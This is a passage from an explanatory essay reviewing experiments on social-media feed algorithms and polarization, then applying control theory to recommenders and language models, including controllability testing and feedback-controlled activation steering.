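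Other experiments in the project had similar results. According to Iyer, removing all reshared posts cut the share of news from untrustworthy sources from 6.2% to 2.5% but did not significantly change polarization. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarization, political knowledge or turnout.

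Meta couldn't block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. Michael Wagner, the professor appointed to assess the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

A more specific problem with the chronological-feed experiment is that Meta ranked the control group's feed more cautiously than usual for part of it. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's normal ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in this period.

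Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would normally have had only about 22% less. The correction is probably smaller, because the drop began after the election and the two teams measured untrustworthiness differently. Still, the experiment is a poor guide to how Facebook's ordinary ranking compares with a chronological feed. The drop also suggests that Meta could probably reduce this kind of content quickly.

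### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All the Meta experiments took something away from people who had been using the platforms for some time. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of switching the algorithm on. In summer 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers recruited US users without X's involvement, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 1,200 of the 4,965 people in the main sample had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

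For those 1,200, switching the algorithm on moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Of this group, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, and 41% viewed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively, compared with 33%. The effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

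Among people who had started with the algorithm, switching it off moved the index by only 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed more posts from political activists and conservatives and fewer than half as many from news organizations. Some users switched to the algorithm began following conservative activists. Accounts a user follows stay in the feed when the algorithm is turned off.

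To test this, the researchers looked at what each person's chronological feed contained at the end of the experiment. Conservative accounts wrote roughly 24% of the posts for people who had been switched to the algorithm, and roughly 15% for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. This difference of 9 percentage points (a 60% increase) comes from a small subsample and could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 16 points. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on which accounts people followed.

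If this explanation is right, X could restore its old setting without restoring its users' old feeds, because the accounts they follow would have changed. It would also help explain why people who deactivated Facebook in a 2018 experiment, and so lost the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm, became less polarized, while those who lost only the algorithm in 2020 did not.

The X experiment compared two groups that people had chosen for themselves before it began, though, and no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. Chronological users were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may also respond to it differently.

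The mechanism can't fully explain Meta's null results either. Even switching X's algorithm on had no measurable effect on affective polarization, one of the main outcomes in the Meta experiments. The attitudes that did change on X were about policies and current events, and these attitudes may be easier to change than feelings about a party.

### Ten days with fewer hostile posts

Affective polarization can change, however, when researchers target hostile posts directly. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered X's feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four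 of them. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024, and the first three served as a baseline. For the next seven, the extension pushed flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added more to other people's. Participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Of the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group at the end, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs.

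So the researchers steered the same attitude in both directions, as intended. Participants also felt less angry and sad while scrolling when hostile posts were rarer, and their use of X did not change significantly. But the confidence intervals for both attitude shifts nearly reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming), and the final survey came only a day after the experiment, when the effects on anger and sadness had already disappeared.

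Piccardi and colleagues probably found an effect where Nyhan and colleagues didn't because they chose a better target. Piccardi's extension cut exposure to hostile political posts by 91%. Nyhan's study demoted like-minded sources on Facebook, which cut the share of uncivil posts by only about a tenth, from 3.15% to 2.81%, because like-minded friends mostly post about things other than politics.

### Five rankers over six months

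In the largest experiment of this kind, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. They ran it from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people, and compared each platform's normal feed with five alternatives:

- One moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
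- Another did the same but also pushed down insults and moral outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both sides would value.
- The last added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

Stray and colleagues registered ten outcomes in advance and pooled the results from the five rankers for the main analysis. Three outcomes changed. Affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038). Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

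If none of the rankers had any effect and the ten outcomes were independent, the chance of at least three passing the usual 5% test would be about 1%. The results are unlikely to be all noise, although polarization passed the test by a smaller margin than experiences did. The effect on polarization is tiny. A shift of 0.027 moves a person from the 50th percentile of polarization to about the 49th.

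The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because people cooled toward their own side. American polarization has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the narrowing reverses roughly two and a half years of growth. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but Piccardi's figure covers only warmth toward the other party, so the two don't measure the same thing.

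The results for individual rankers were harder to predict than the average. The news ranker was meant to make people better informed but didn't. It reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, the most of any ranker, but worsened people's reported experiences by 0.068. The ranker that demoted outrage reduced polarization by nearly as much, 0.042, without significantly worsening users' experience. The other three had no statistically significant effect on polarization, though their estimates pointed the same way, and the data can't establish that any ranker was better than another.

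The rise in use of X was also surprising, because one would expect any change to a feed tuned for engagement to reduce its use, as happened on Facebook. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why the platforms differed. The team suggests that people's experiences may have worsened because it had no chance to test and refine the rankers with users, or because news about the other side is "kind of a downer".

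Two other experiments also suggest that changing a feed does not necessarily change attitudes. A summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an eight-week test on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. The researchers gave each of 2,000 partisan users one of three feeds. Compared with an engagement-based feed, the one designed to play down extreme users reduced moral outrage and toxic posts and gave people a more accurate idea of what others consider acceptable. But it did not significantly reduce hostility between the parties.

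The other was a controlled online experiment, described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*. A thousand people stated their beliefs, read a feed of three posts, and then stated their beliefs again. Posts chosen because the reader's own political side had approved them left people more polarized and their beliefs less accurate than any other selection did, yet readers rated these feeds as more insightful. An effect is easier to find in this setting because people only read the feed between the two questions. The study adds to the evidence from the news ranker that what users like can conflict with what improves their beliefs.

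### A simulated platform with six reforms

Outside researchers who can't rebuild a whole social network can simulate one. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, created 500 artificial users, each played by a language model with a personality based on a real respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps the users posted about news stories, reposted each other and chose whom to follow. Each user's feed held ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular posts from elsewhere.

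Three familiar problems appeared. About 92% of follows were between users of the same party, a tenth of users had at least three-quarters of the followers, and more partisan users had slightly more influence. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six reforms, running each five times.

| Reform | Concentration of attention | Same-party following | Advantage of partisan users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show unfollowed accounts' posts newest first | Fell sharply | Did not fall | Grew |
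| Show less of what others repost heavily | Fell somewhat | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Boost posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Favor empathy and reasoning | Rose slightly | Fell slightly | Shrank substantially |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide user biographies | Rose slightly | Little change | Little change |

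No reform fixed all three problems, and the two most effective ones each made something worse. Showing the newest posts first cut the largest following from about 203 users to 56, but extreme users gained influence, perhaps because their posts stood out more in an unfiltered feed. Favoring posts that showed empathy and reasoning lowered the share of follows within the same party only from about 92% to 87%, and concentrated attention on the few posts that scored well.

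Larooij and Törnberg attribute the problems to a loop between reposting and following. People repost what provokes them, others discover accounts through those reposts, and the new follows determine what everyone sees next. The researchers conclude that the architecture of social media may contribute more to the problems than its algorithms do.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the results. The basic simulation already used a kind of algorithm, since half of each feed consisted of popular posts, and removing them greatly reduced inequality. Their case is stronger for same-party following, which persisted in the newest-first version. They describe their reforms as more extreme than any real platform would try, and therefore as an upper limit on what such changes could achieve. But the four ranking reforms altered only half of each feed, so a complete change might do more.

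The more basic objection is that the users were language models. A model told to play a Republican may act out a stereotype and follow other Republicans more faithfully than a real person would. On the real Facebook, the median user got about half of their posts from like-minded sources. That figure measures exposure rather than follows, but the contrast with the simulation's 92% suggests that the simulated users were too partisan. Two other language models produced the same basic patterns, which shows only that the result doesn't depend on one particular model. Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point for further inquiry. The simulation is best read as showing that reforms can have conflicting effects, not as forecasting how large those effects would be.

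### Stubborn outcomes or limited experiments?

These small effects have two possible explanations. Attitudes across a population may be hard to control because they depend far more on upbringing, friends, television and events than on the order of posts. Or the experiments may have been too small, too short or too limited in scope to show what a platform could do.

Sample size is the least convincing of these explanations. The Meta experiment on like-minded sources could have detected a smaller effect on affective polarization than the one Stray and colleagues later found. It is harder to judge whether the trials were too short. Piccardi and colleagues found a change within a week, and Stray and colleagues did not find a larger one after months. Stray and colleagues argue that people adjust to a new algorithm in about three months, so their experiment probably captured the lasting effect.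 But none of these trials could undo years of earlier use, and the X experiment suggests that earlier use matters.

The strongest objection is that they changed only part of the system. The browser extensions didn't work on phones, where most people use social media. Participants' friends kept their normal feeds, so the old ranking still shaped what those friends saw and shared. Above all, creators had no reason to change what they posted, because so few of their viewers were affected. Fewer than 7,000 people received one of the five prosocial rankers, while Facebook alone had 231 million monthly US users in 2020. Of every million Americans who saw a politician's post, only about 30 would have been in the experiment.

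Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this omission matters because people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what is available for everyone to read. An experiment that changes the feeds of scattered individuals misses this effect. The 2018 Facebook change reached everyone, and the Polish party estimated that its posts went from 50% negative to 80% in response, a far larger shift than any change in attitudes that the randomized trials found.

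The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team therefore expects its rankers to work better if a platform adopts them. People who are less polarized share less polarizing material, and politicians and journalists might write more constructively if that brought them a larger audience. This is plausible, but Facebook expected its new ranking to bring people closer together, and publishers and political parties responded by provoking arguments. Creators might likewise learn to write hostile posts that a classifier scores as compassionate. The effects that the trials left out could increase, cancel or outweigh the measured benefits.

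The experiments are too limited to show that a platform has little influence on society, and they provide no evidence that it can choose what effect it has. The best-supported claim so far is that researchers can make people feel slightly warmer or colder toward the opposing party by changing how much hostile content they see, though the side effects were hard to predict.

To find out more, a platform would have to change its ranking for whole countries or communities, chosen at random, so that creators there also faced the new incentives. This is technically possible, since Facebook has already adjusted its ranking for individual countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are now building feeds that Bluesky users can choose. Their uptake will show whether people want them, but creators will have little reason to adapt until much of their audience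 has switched.

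## Feedback loops and the limits control theory sets

The experiments on feeds changed what some users saw while most of their friends and the creators they followed behaved as before. To study what happens when everyone responds at once, researchers use models, mostly from control theory. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) traces the link between control and AI to the 1940s. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener formalized cybernetics, which treats feedback as the basic mechanism of self-regulating systems.

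### One opinion and one recommender

In control theory, a system's state is everything about its present that affects its future, such as a person's opinions or the accounts they follow. In the X experiment, the followed accounts were the part of the state that seemed to outlast the algorithm. An input, such as a recommended post, acts on the state from outside. An output is something an observer can measure, such as a click. The system has feedback when its outputs influence its later inputs.

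Suppose x measures how strongly a user holds some opinion, with 0 as neutral, and r measures how strongly the recommended posts express it. Each day,

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.15r(t) + 0.02.

The user keeps 80% of yesterday's opinion, the posts add 0.15 times their strength, and friends, news and everything else add 0.02. The recommender matches posts to the user by setting r = kx, where the operator chooses k. The numbers are invented, and the example generously assumes that the recommender can read the opinion exactly. Substituting for r gives

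x(t+1) = (0.8 + 0.15k)x(t) + 0.02.

The factor in parentheses is the loop gain, which multiplies any deviation each time around the loop. The opinion settles where x(t+1) = x(t), at x = 0.02/(0.2 − 0.15k).

| k | Loop gain | Resting value | Rise in resting value if k is 0.01 higher | Days to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.012 | 14 |
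| 1.2 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 34 |
| 1.4 | 1.01 | none | – | – |

The effect of changing k is easy to predict over a single day. If a user's opinion is at 0.4, raising k from 1 to 1.2 moves it to 0.412 the next day, and raising k to 1.4 moves it to 0.424, so doubling the change in k doubles the effect. In the long run, however, the opinion settles at 1.0 with k = 1.2 but grows without limit with k = 1.4, because the loop gain exceeds 1 when k is above 4/3.

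A short test would miss most of this, because a week after the operator raises k to 1.2, the user is at about 0.48, only 13% of the way to the new resting value. Small errors in the model also matter more as the loop gain nears 1. If the user really keeps 81% of yesterday's opinion instead of 80%, the resting value at k = 1.2 is 2.0 instead of 1.0. At k = 0, the same error only raises the resting value from 0.1 to 0.105.

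Real opinions can't grow forever, so something outside the equation has to stop them. If the strongest available post has r = 1, the opinion stops at 0.85 for every k above about 1.18. In that range, the outcome depends on the supply of posts, not on the operator's setting.

Feedback can also hold a system steady. Suppose the recommender has a target of 0.4 and sets r = 0.4 + 2(0.4 − x), showing milder posts when the opinion is too strong. The loop gain is now 0.5. If outside influences rise from 0.02 to 0.03, the opinion rises only from 0.4 to 0.42. It would rise to 0.45 if r were fixed at 0.4, and to 0.6 if the recommender matched the user with k = 1. But overcorrecting can destabilize the system. If the rule multiplies the error by more than 12 instead of by 2, the loop gain falls below −1 and the opinion swings from one side of the target to the other by growing amounts.

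A thermostat works like the correcting rule, and a feed that gives people more of what they already like works like r = kx. To use the correcting rule, a platform would have to measure the opinion, and someone would have to decide that 0.4 is the right level.

### Loops among users

De Pasquale and colleagues describe a starker version in which the recommender shows only extreme content. Opinions run from 0 to 1. Users above 0.5 see content at 1, everyone else sees content at 0, and each view moves the user's opinion a fixed fraction of the way toward the content. If that fraction is a tenth, two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach about 0.83 and 0.17 after ten views.

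Random recommendations weaken this loop. When one recommendation in five is random, a user whose opinion is above 0.5 sees content that averages 0.9, so their opinion hovers near 0.9 instead of approaching 1. In a simulation of 100 users over 30 steps, adding more random content reduced both polarization and engagement. The drop in engagement follows from the assumption that people engage with what they agree with, but De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with posts that enrage them.

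Other assumptions give quite different results. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated a feed like TikTok's, where users can like or dislike a video and choose how long to watch. Populations that started out neutral were prone to polarization, while those already polarized did not become more so. Promoting viral content could reduce polarization. So a platform can't predict which way its users will move just from knowing that a feedback loop exists.

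A recommender can also change who its users are. In another example from De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform has 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in another. In each round, it recommends something to 40% of the smaller group and 50% of the larger. Users who get no recommendation leave, and newcomers join each group in proportion to its current size. Under these rules, the smaller group shrinks on average from 49.5% of users to about 26% after 10 rounds and 11% after 20. The platform's data then come mostly from the larger group, which makes it harder to learn what the smaller group would have liked.

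### Creators who adapt or leave

Creators respond to ranking by making more of what gets engagement, as the political parties did after Facebook's 2018 change. In the opinion example, suppose the operator sets k = 1.2 after testing it on existing posts. If creators then make their posts 15% stronger, the effective k rises to 1.38 and the loop gain to 1.007, so a setting that was stable when tested becomes unstable. An experiment on scattered users would not have revealed this.

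Creators may also quit. De Pasquale and colleagues imagine 210 users and three creators, one popular, one niche and one whom almost nobody likes. Two groups of 100 users value the popular creator's posts at 0.9 each. A group of 10 values the niche creator's posts at 0.9 and the popular creator's at 0.2. If each user sees one post, the ranking that maximizes immediate value shows the popular creator to the two large groups and the niche creator to the small one. The niche creator then reaches fewer than 5% of users. In the model, creators who reach much less than 10% almost always quit. When the niche creator quits, the small group is left with the popular creator's posts, which it values at 0.2.

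One remedy is to guarantee every creator a minimum audience. Reaching 30 of the 210 users would make a creator almost certain to stay. The platform could find the niche creator's extra 20 viewers in a large group that values the niche posts at 0.4, which would lower the feed's total value by about 5%. The same guarantee for the creator nobody likes would lower it by another 14%. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore also consider a guarantee that depends on how much users value each creator's posts, which can keep the niche creator without promoting the unpopular one. They add that if the unpopular creator is the only one who expresses some viewpoint, a platform may need that creator to limit polarization.

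In this example, fairness is a choice to favor a small group. The total value is 182 if the niche creator leaves and 179 if the platform finds 30 viewers to keep the creator. They argue that fairness can improve a platform's performance over time, which may be true in richer models.

### Why fairness at each step can fail over time

A platform can satisfy a fairness rule every time it ranks posts and still end up with an unfair result, because the feedback loop keeps running between rankings. In the example with two groups of users, suppose the platform had to give both groups the same 45% chance of a recommendation. Each group's share of users would then stop changing on average, so a group that had already fallen to 10% would stay near 10%.

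A rule that applies to every ranking can also make rankings less relevant to readers than necessary. If a news site must give local news a certain amount of attention, it can provide most of it on days when readers want local news anyway. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simple controller for this. If the target is 700 views a week and local news has 240 views by the end of the third day, it is 60 short of the 300 that a steady pace would have produced. The ranker then adds a bonus proportional to that shortfall to every local story's score. The bonus shrinks as local news catches up.

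This controller can meet an exposure target, but choosing a target that keeps users and creators on the platform requires a model of how both groups respond over months. De Pasquale and colleagues list the shortage of tested models among the field's main obstacles. Research on lending, hiring and education shows that the same fairness rule can help a group, harm it or have no effect, depending on how people respond.

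### Rewarding engagement too much

An operator might let an algorithm choose the recommendations by giving it an objective that rewards engagement and penalizes polarization. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, worked out when such an objective leads to a stable loop. For one user and one topic, with the user's baseline opinion at 0, the cost to minimize is essentially

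qx² + cr² − exr.

Here q penalizes extreme opinions, c penalizes strong recommendations, and e rewards agreement between the opinion x and the recommendation r. For any given opinion, the cheapest recommendation is r = (e/2c)x, which is the matching rule again with k = e/2c. Substituting it leaves a cost of

(q − e²/4c)x².

The objective penalizes extreme opinions if q is greater than e²/4c and increasingly favors them if q is smaller. With q = c = 1, the boundary is e = 2. The value of q − e²/4c is about 0.10 at e = 1.9 and about −0.10 at e = 2.1, so a modest increase in the engagement weight e reverses what the objective favors. Because e is squared, doubling it quadruples the penalty q needed to discourage extreme opinions.

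With many users and topics, Mariano and Frasca prove that a similar condition is sufficient for a unique best policy that keeps the loop stable. When the condition fails, stability is not guaranteed. In one of their examples, the best policy exists but lets an opinion grow without limit. In another, policies can get ever closer to some lowest cost, but none reaches it.

A third example is simplest with a single topic. Let q = 9, c = 1 and e = 6. The cost is then 9x² + r² − 6xr, which equals (r − 3x)². It is zero whenever the recommendation is three times as strong as the opinion, however extreme the opinion is. If the opinion changes at the rate −2x + r, the zero-cost policy r = 3x makes it change at the rate x, so it grows exponentially. The reward for engagement exactly cancels the objective's heavy penalty on extreme opinions.

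Adding a penalty for recommendations that are far from the user's current opinion, as Mariano and Frasca do in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), helps only a little in the one-user case. No matter how heavy the new penalty is, it can raise the largest safe e from 2√(qc) to at most q + c. With q = 4 and c = 1, the limit rises from 4 to at most 5. When q = c, the limit doesn't change.

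If the weights satisfy the condition, standard methods can compute a stabilizing policy. Mariano and Frasca develop this approach in *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026). The best policy may need every user's opinions to choose each recommendation, so they also design policies that use less information but usually perform somewhat worse.

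These results assume that the recommender knows everyone's opinions and the network of influence between them, that the network never changes, and that recommendations can be arbitrarily strong. No platform meets these conditions, so Facebook and X can't use the formula to decide what weight to put on comments. The formula does show that adding a penalty for polarization to an objective works only if the penalty is large compared with the square of the engagement weight.

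### When a model changes the data used to judge it

Developers usually judge a model by how well it predicts new data. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for cases where the predictions change that data. A model that predicts which videos people will watch, for example, also influences which videos they see.

Suppose a model predicts that a share θ of users will watch a certain kind of video, and the platform displays videos with higher predictions more prominently. The share who actually watch is 0.10 + 0.5θ. If the model starts by predicting 0%, 10% of users watch. After retraining on that result, it predicts 10%, and 15% watch. The next prediction is 15%, and 17.5% watch. The predictions settle at 20%, where the model is exactly right, although half of those viewers watch only because of its prediction.

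Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data doesn't shift too much when the model changes. In the example, the 0.5 acts as the loop gain and has to be below 1. The theorem doesn't directly cover modern recommenders, because the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters.

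A stable model may not have the lowest possible error. If each user is scored as 1 for watching and 0 for not watching, the average squared error at the stable prediction of 20% is 0.16. If the model always predicted 0, only 10% would watch and the error would be 0.10. A system optimized only for accuracy, taking its own influence into account, would hide the videos because people who rarely watch are easier to predict.

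Feedback loops also affect testing. An engineer who evaluates a new ranker on last month's clicks is using data the old ranker helped produce. Something similar happened with OpenAI's goblins, when one model's answers became training examples for the next.

### Ten responses to a thousand disturbances

Control theory also has general results about what no controller can do, and writers on AI often cite three of them. The oldest in common use outside engineering is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. A table can illustrate it, with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response, and the resulting outcome in each cell. A regulator with 10 responses to 1,000 disturbances must use at least one response for 100 or more of them. If no outcome repeats within a column, those disturbances all lead to different outcomes, so at least 100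 outcomes remain whatever the regulator does.

The law is a theorem for any system that meets this condition, including a learned one, and the opinion example meets it. Suppose each of 1,000 users has a different outside influence in place of the 0.02, and the operator can give each user one of ten values of k below 4/3. At least 100 users must then share a value of k, and users with the same k come to rest at different values, so there must be at least 100 resting values. But Ashby's law limits only the number of outcomes, not how close together they are. The resting values might all lie between 0.40 and 0.41, which would be good enough for most purposes.

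For chatbots the condition often fails, because one response can deal with many disturbances. A standard refusal, for example, is an acceptable outcome for many different harmful requests. In such cases the law is only an analogy, and Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) use it that way in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they list requisite variety as one of four requirements, alongside the ability to set goals, a working control loop and sufficiently aligned goals. By variety they mean the capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which includes physical power and how often a controller can intervene. The four requirements are a useful checklist, but Ashby's proof doesn't establish them.

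### Does a good controller have to be a model?

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* in 1970. People often take it to mean that nobody can control an AI system without understanding its internals, or that any capable controller must contain a model of the world.

The proof establishes much less. Conant and Ashby consider a regulator that responds to the state of a system, and they call it good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are. If a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, always giving the better of the two won't increase the entropy, because mixing them never makes the outcomes more predictable than the better response alone. The simplest good regulator therefore gives one fixed response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping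 a model.

Under that definition, a regulator that always does the same thing can count as a model if it happens to be optimal. The theorem doesn't require the regulator to predict anything or to represent the system's inner workings. A regulator can also achieve low entropy and still fail, since a feed that made every user equally angry would have an outcome entropy of zero.

The theorem applies to any learned system that fits its setup, but it implies little about such a system. The popular claim about understanding AI is at best an analogy. The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976, is closer to the popular reading. Under this principle, a controller that fully cancels a persistent disturbance, even when the system changes slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For a constant disturbance,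 the copy is a running total of past errors.

### Less error in one place, more in another

The third result concerns the speed of disturbances. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, published it in 1945. Let S(ω) be the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without, for disturbances that oscillate at frequency ω. Feedback helps where S is below 1 and hurts where it is above 1. Under the right conditions,

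the integral of ln S(ω) over all frequencies = 0.

Reducing disturbances in one range of frequencies must therefore amplify them in another. Cutting them to a tenth across a band of width 1 must be offset by log amplification totaling ln 10, or about 2.3, at other frequencies. Disturbances grow by about 26% if the controller can spread this amplification evenly over a band of width 10, but tenfold if only another band of width 1 is available.

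This result requires a linear loop that does not change over time, is stable both with and without feedback, and has a response that falls off fast enough at high frequencies. If the system is unstable without feedback, the integral is positive and the tradeoff is worse. A matching result holds for systems that update in discrete steps if the controller acts with at least one step of delay.

The correcting rule from the opinion example meets the conditions for a system that moves in steps. With a target of 0.4 and an error multiplier of 2, feedback cut the effect of a constant disturbance from 0.05 to 0.02, or 40% of its original size. But if outside influences push the opinion up one day and down the next, the same rule makes the swings 20% larger because it reacts to the previous day's opinion.

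Bode's integral applies to a learned system only when a linear feedback loop describes the system, though it can hold approximately for small movements around a resting point. It concerns tradeoffs between different frequencies of one signal, not between different behaviors. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why training against flattery might make a chatbot ruder, although people may compare that effect to a waterbed, where pushing down one spot raises another. The spillover from activation steering has other causes, and no conservation law requires it.

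### Language models as control systems

Nosrati and colleagues compare RLHF to a control loop in which reinforcement learning acts as a controller, using people's feedback to correct the language model. The comparison is fair for training, but once the developer releases the model, its parameters stay fixed until the next round of training, so the loop corrects nothing in the meantime.

Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that alignment research should make formal control theory central, because current methods offer evidence about specific models but few guarantees that generalize. Perrier replies to the objection that language models are too complex for this by arguing that stochastic control can work with uncertainty and provide limits that hold with high probability. But Perrier's example treats a safety score as a known linear function of the model's parameters, plus noise. Nobody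 has such a function for a large language model, and finding a usable substitute is most of the problem.

Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the model as a black box. For a feature such as formality, they define the reachable set of an opening prompt as every value that some user input can produce, and the controllable set as the values that can be reached from all, or nearly all, opening prompts.

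To estimate a reachable set, they divide the possible values into N bins, draw user inputs at random, and record which bins the model's outputs land in. If random inputs hit a bin with probability p, then m independent dialogues all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one of up to N such bins is no more than N(1 − p)^m. To keep that below δ, the tester needs

m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p),

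and the theorem also asks for at least N dialogues. With 10 bins, p = 1% and δ = 5%, this comes to 528 dialogues. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the model works, which is its great attraction.

A bin labeled "unreachable" may still be reachable, because the test can overlook any bin that random inputs hit less than 1% of the time. If one random prompt in a million produces some dangerous answer, 528 dialogues will almost certainly miss it, but a determined user might find such a prompt.

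To estimate the controllable set, Cheng and colleagues repeat the procedure from many random openings and keep only the values that appear every time. If a value counts as controllable when it is reachable from at least 90% of openings, and the two error settings are 5%, their formula gives 57 openings. A value just below the 90% threshold would appear in all 57 cases only about 0.25% of the time. An error at any one opening can spoil the result, so each reachable set needs a stricter δ. With δ at 0.05%, mapping one feature in ten bins takes 986 dialogues per opening, or about 56,000 in total, for an overall confidence of about 92%.

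### How fragile control turned out to be

The experiments used simple requests and openings unrelated to the task, which should have made control easier. For formality, Cheng and colleagues let each model try up to five times. After each attempt, the user told the model the text's score, the target score, and whether the text was too formal or too informal. Without worked examples, none of the three main models covered the full range within five turns.

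With this kind of feedback, the models often overshot the target, although one would expect them to move steadily closer to it. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, the overshooting was more visible when the prompt included worked examples. With five examples, Gemma3-4B did eventually cover the full range, as Qwen3-4B did. Examples helped these two models more than feedback did, while SmolLM3-3B benefited more from feedback.

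Success on one task also predicted little about success on another. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing even or odd numbers and text of a requested length, but poorly calibrated on formality. Image generators did even worse. Asked for 0 to 20 objects on a white background, the best model, FLUX-s, tended to draw more objects when the requested number was higher, with a correlation above 0.9, but its count was typically off by about 3.5. The image models were worse at placing an object in a requested corner than at counting, and they could not control color saturation.

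Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile and that developers should test for it instead of assuming it. The evidence supports this for small open models controlled by prompts. The largest language model they tested had 14 billion parameters, and larger models covered more of the formality range, so current frontier models may do much better on these tasks. However, the results don't show that larger models are controllable on untested tasks.

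### Feedback between a model's layers

Cheng and colleagues measure control without supplying a controller. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) try to supply one in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* by applying the PID controller, the most common design in industry, to activation steering. A PID controller adds up three corrections. The proportional part responds to the current error, the integral part to the sum of past errors, and the derivative part to how fast the error is changing.

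In their version, the model's layers take the place of time. The error r(k) is the usual difference between the average activations of the two groups of prompts, taken at layer k. The steering vector at that layer is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)],

where the three K's set the strength of each part. Nguyen and colleagues show that common steering methods use only the proportional part. That part alone usually leaves some error, just as the correcting rule in the opinion example let a disturbance move the opinion from 0.4 to 0.42. The integral part keeps growing until the error is gone, but it can overshoot, and the derivative part damps the overshoot. They saw this pattern in a randomly initialized model with 150 layers and in a trained Qwen model with 3 billion parameters.

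The stability result covers the average error as it passes from layer to layer. Nguyen and colleagues approximate each layer by an average linear map and treat everything the map leaves out as a disturbance. They assume that no layer stretches the error by more than a factor M, and that with proportional steering each layer shrinks the error to at most a fraction q of its size. If q + M × K_i is below 1, where K_i is the integral gain, bounded disturbances can cause only bounded errors, and this still holds with a small enough derivative term. The integral term cancels the part of the disturbance that steering can affect, but no choice of gains removes the rest.

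This guarantee covers only the average activations over two sets of prompts, not individual prompts, the text the model writes, or any behavior other than the target. The feedback is also limited, because the method computes the vectors in advance from training prompts and applies the same ones to every new prompt, whatever their effect.

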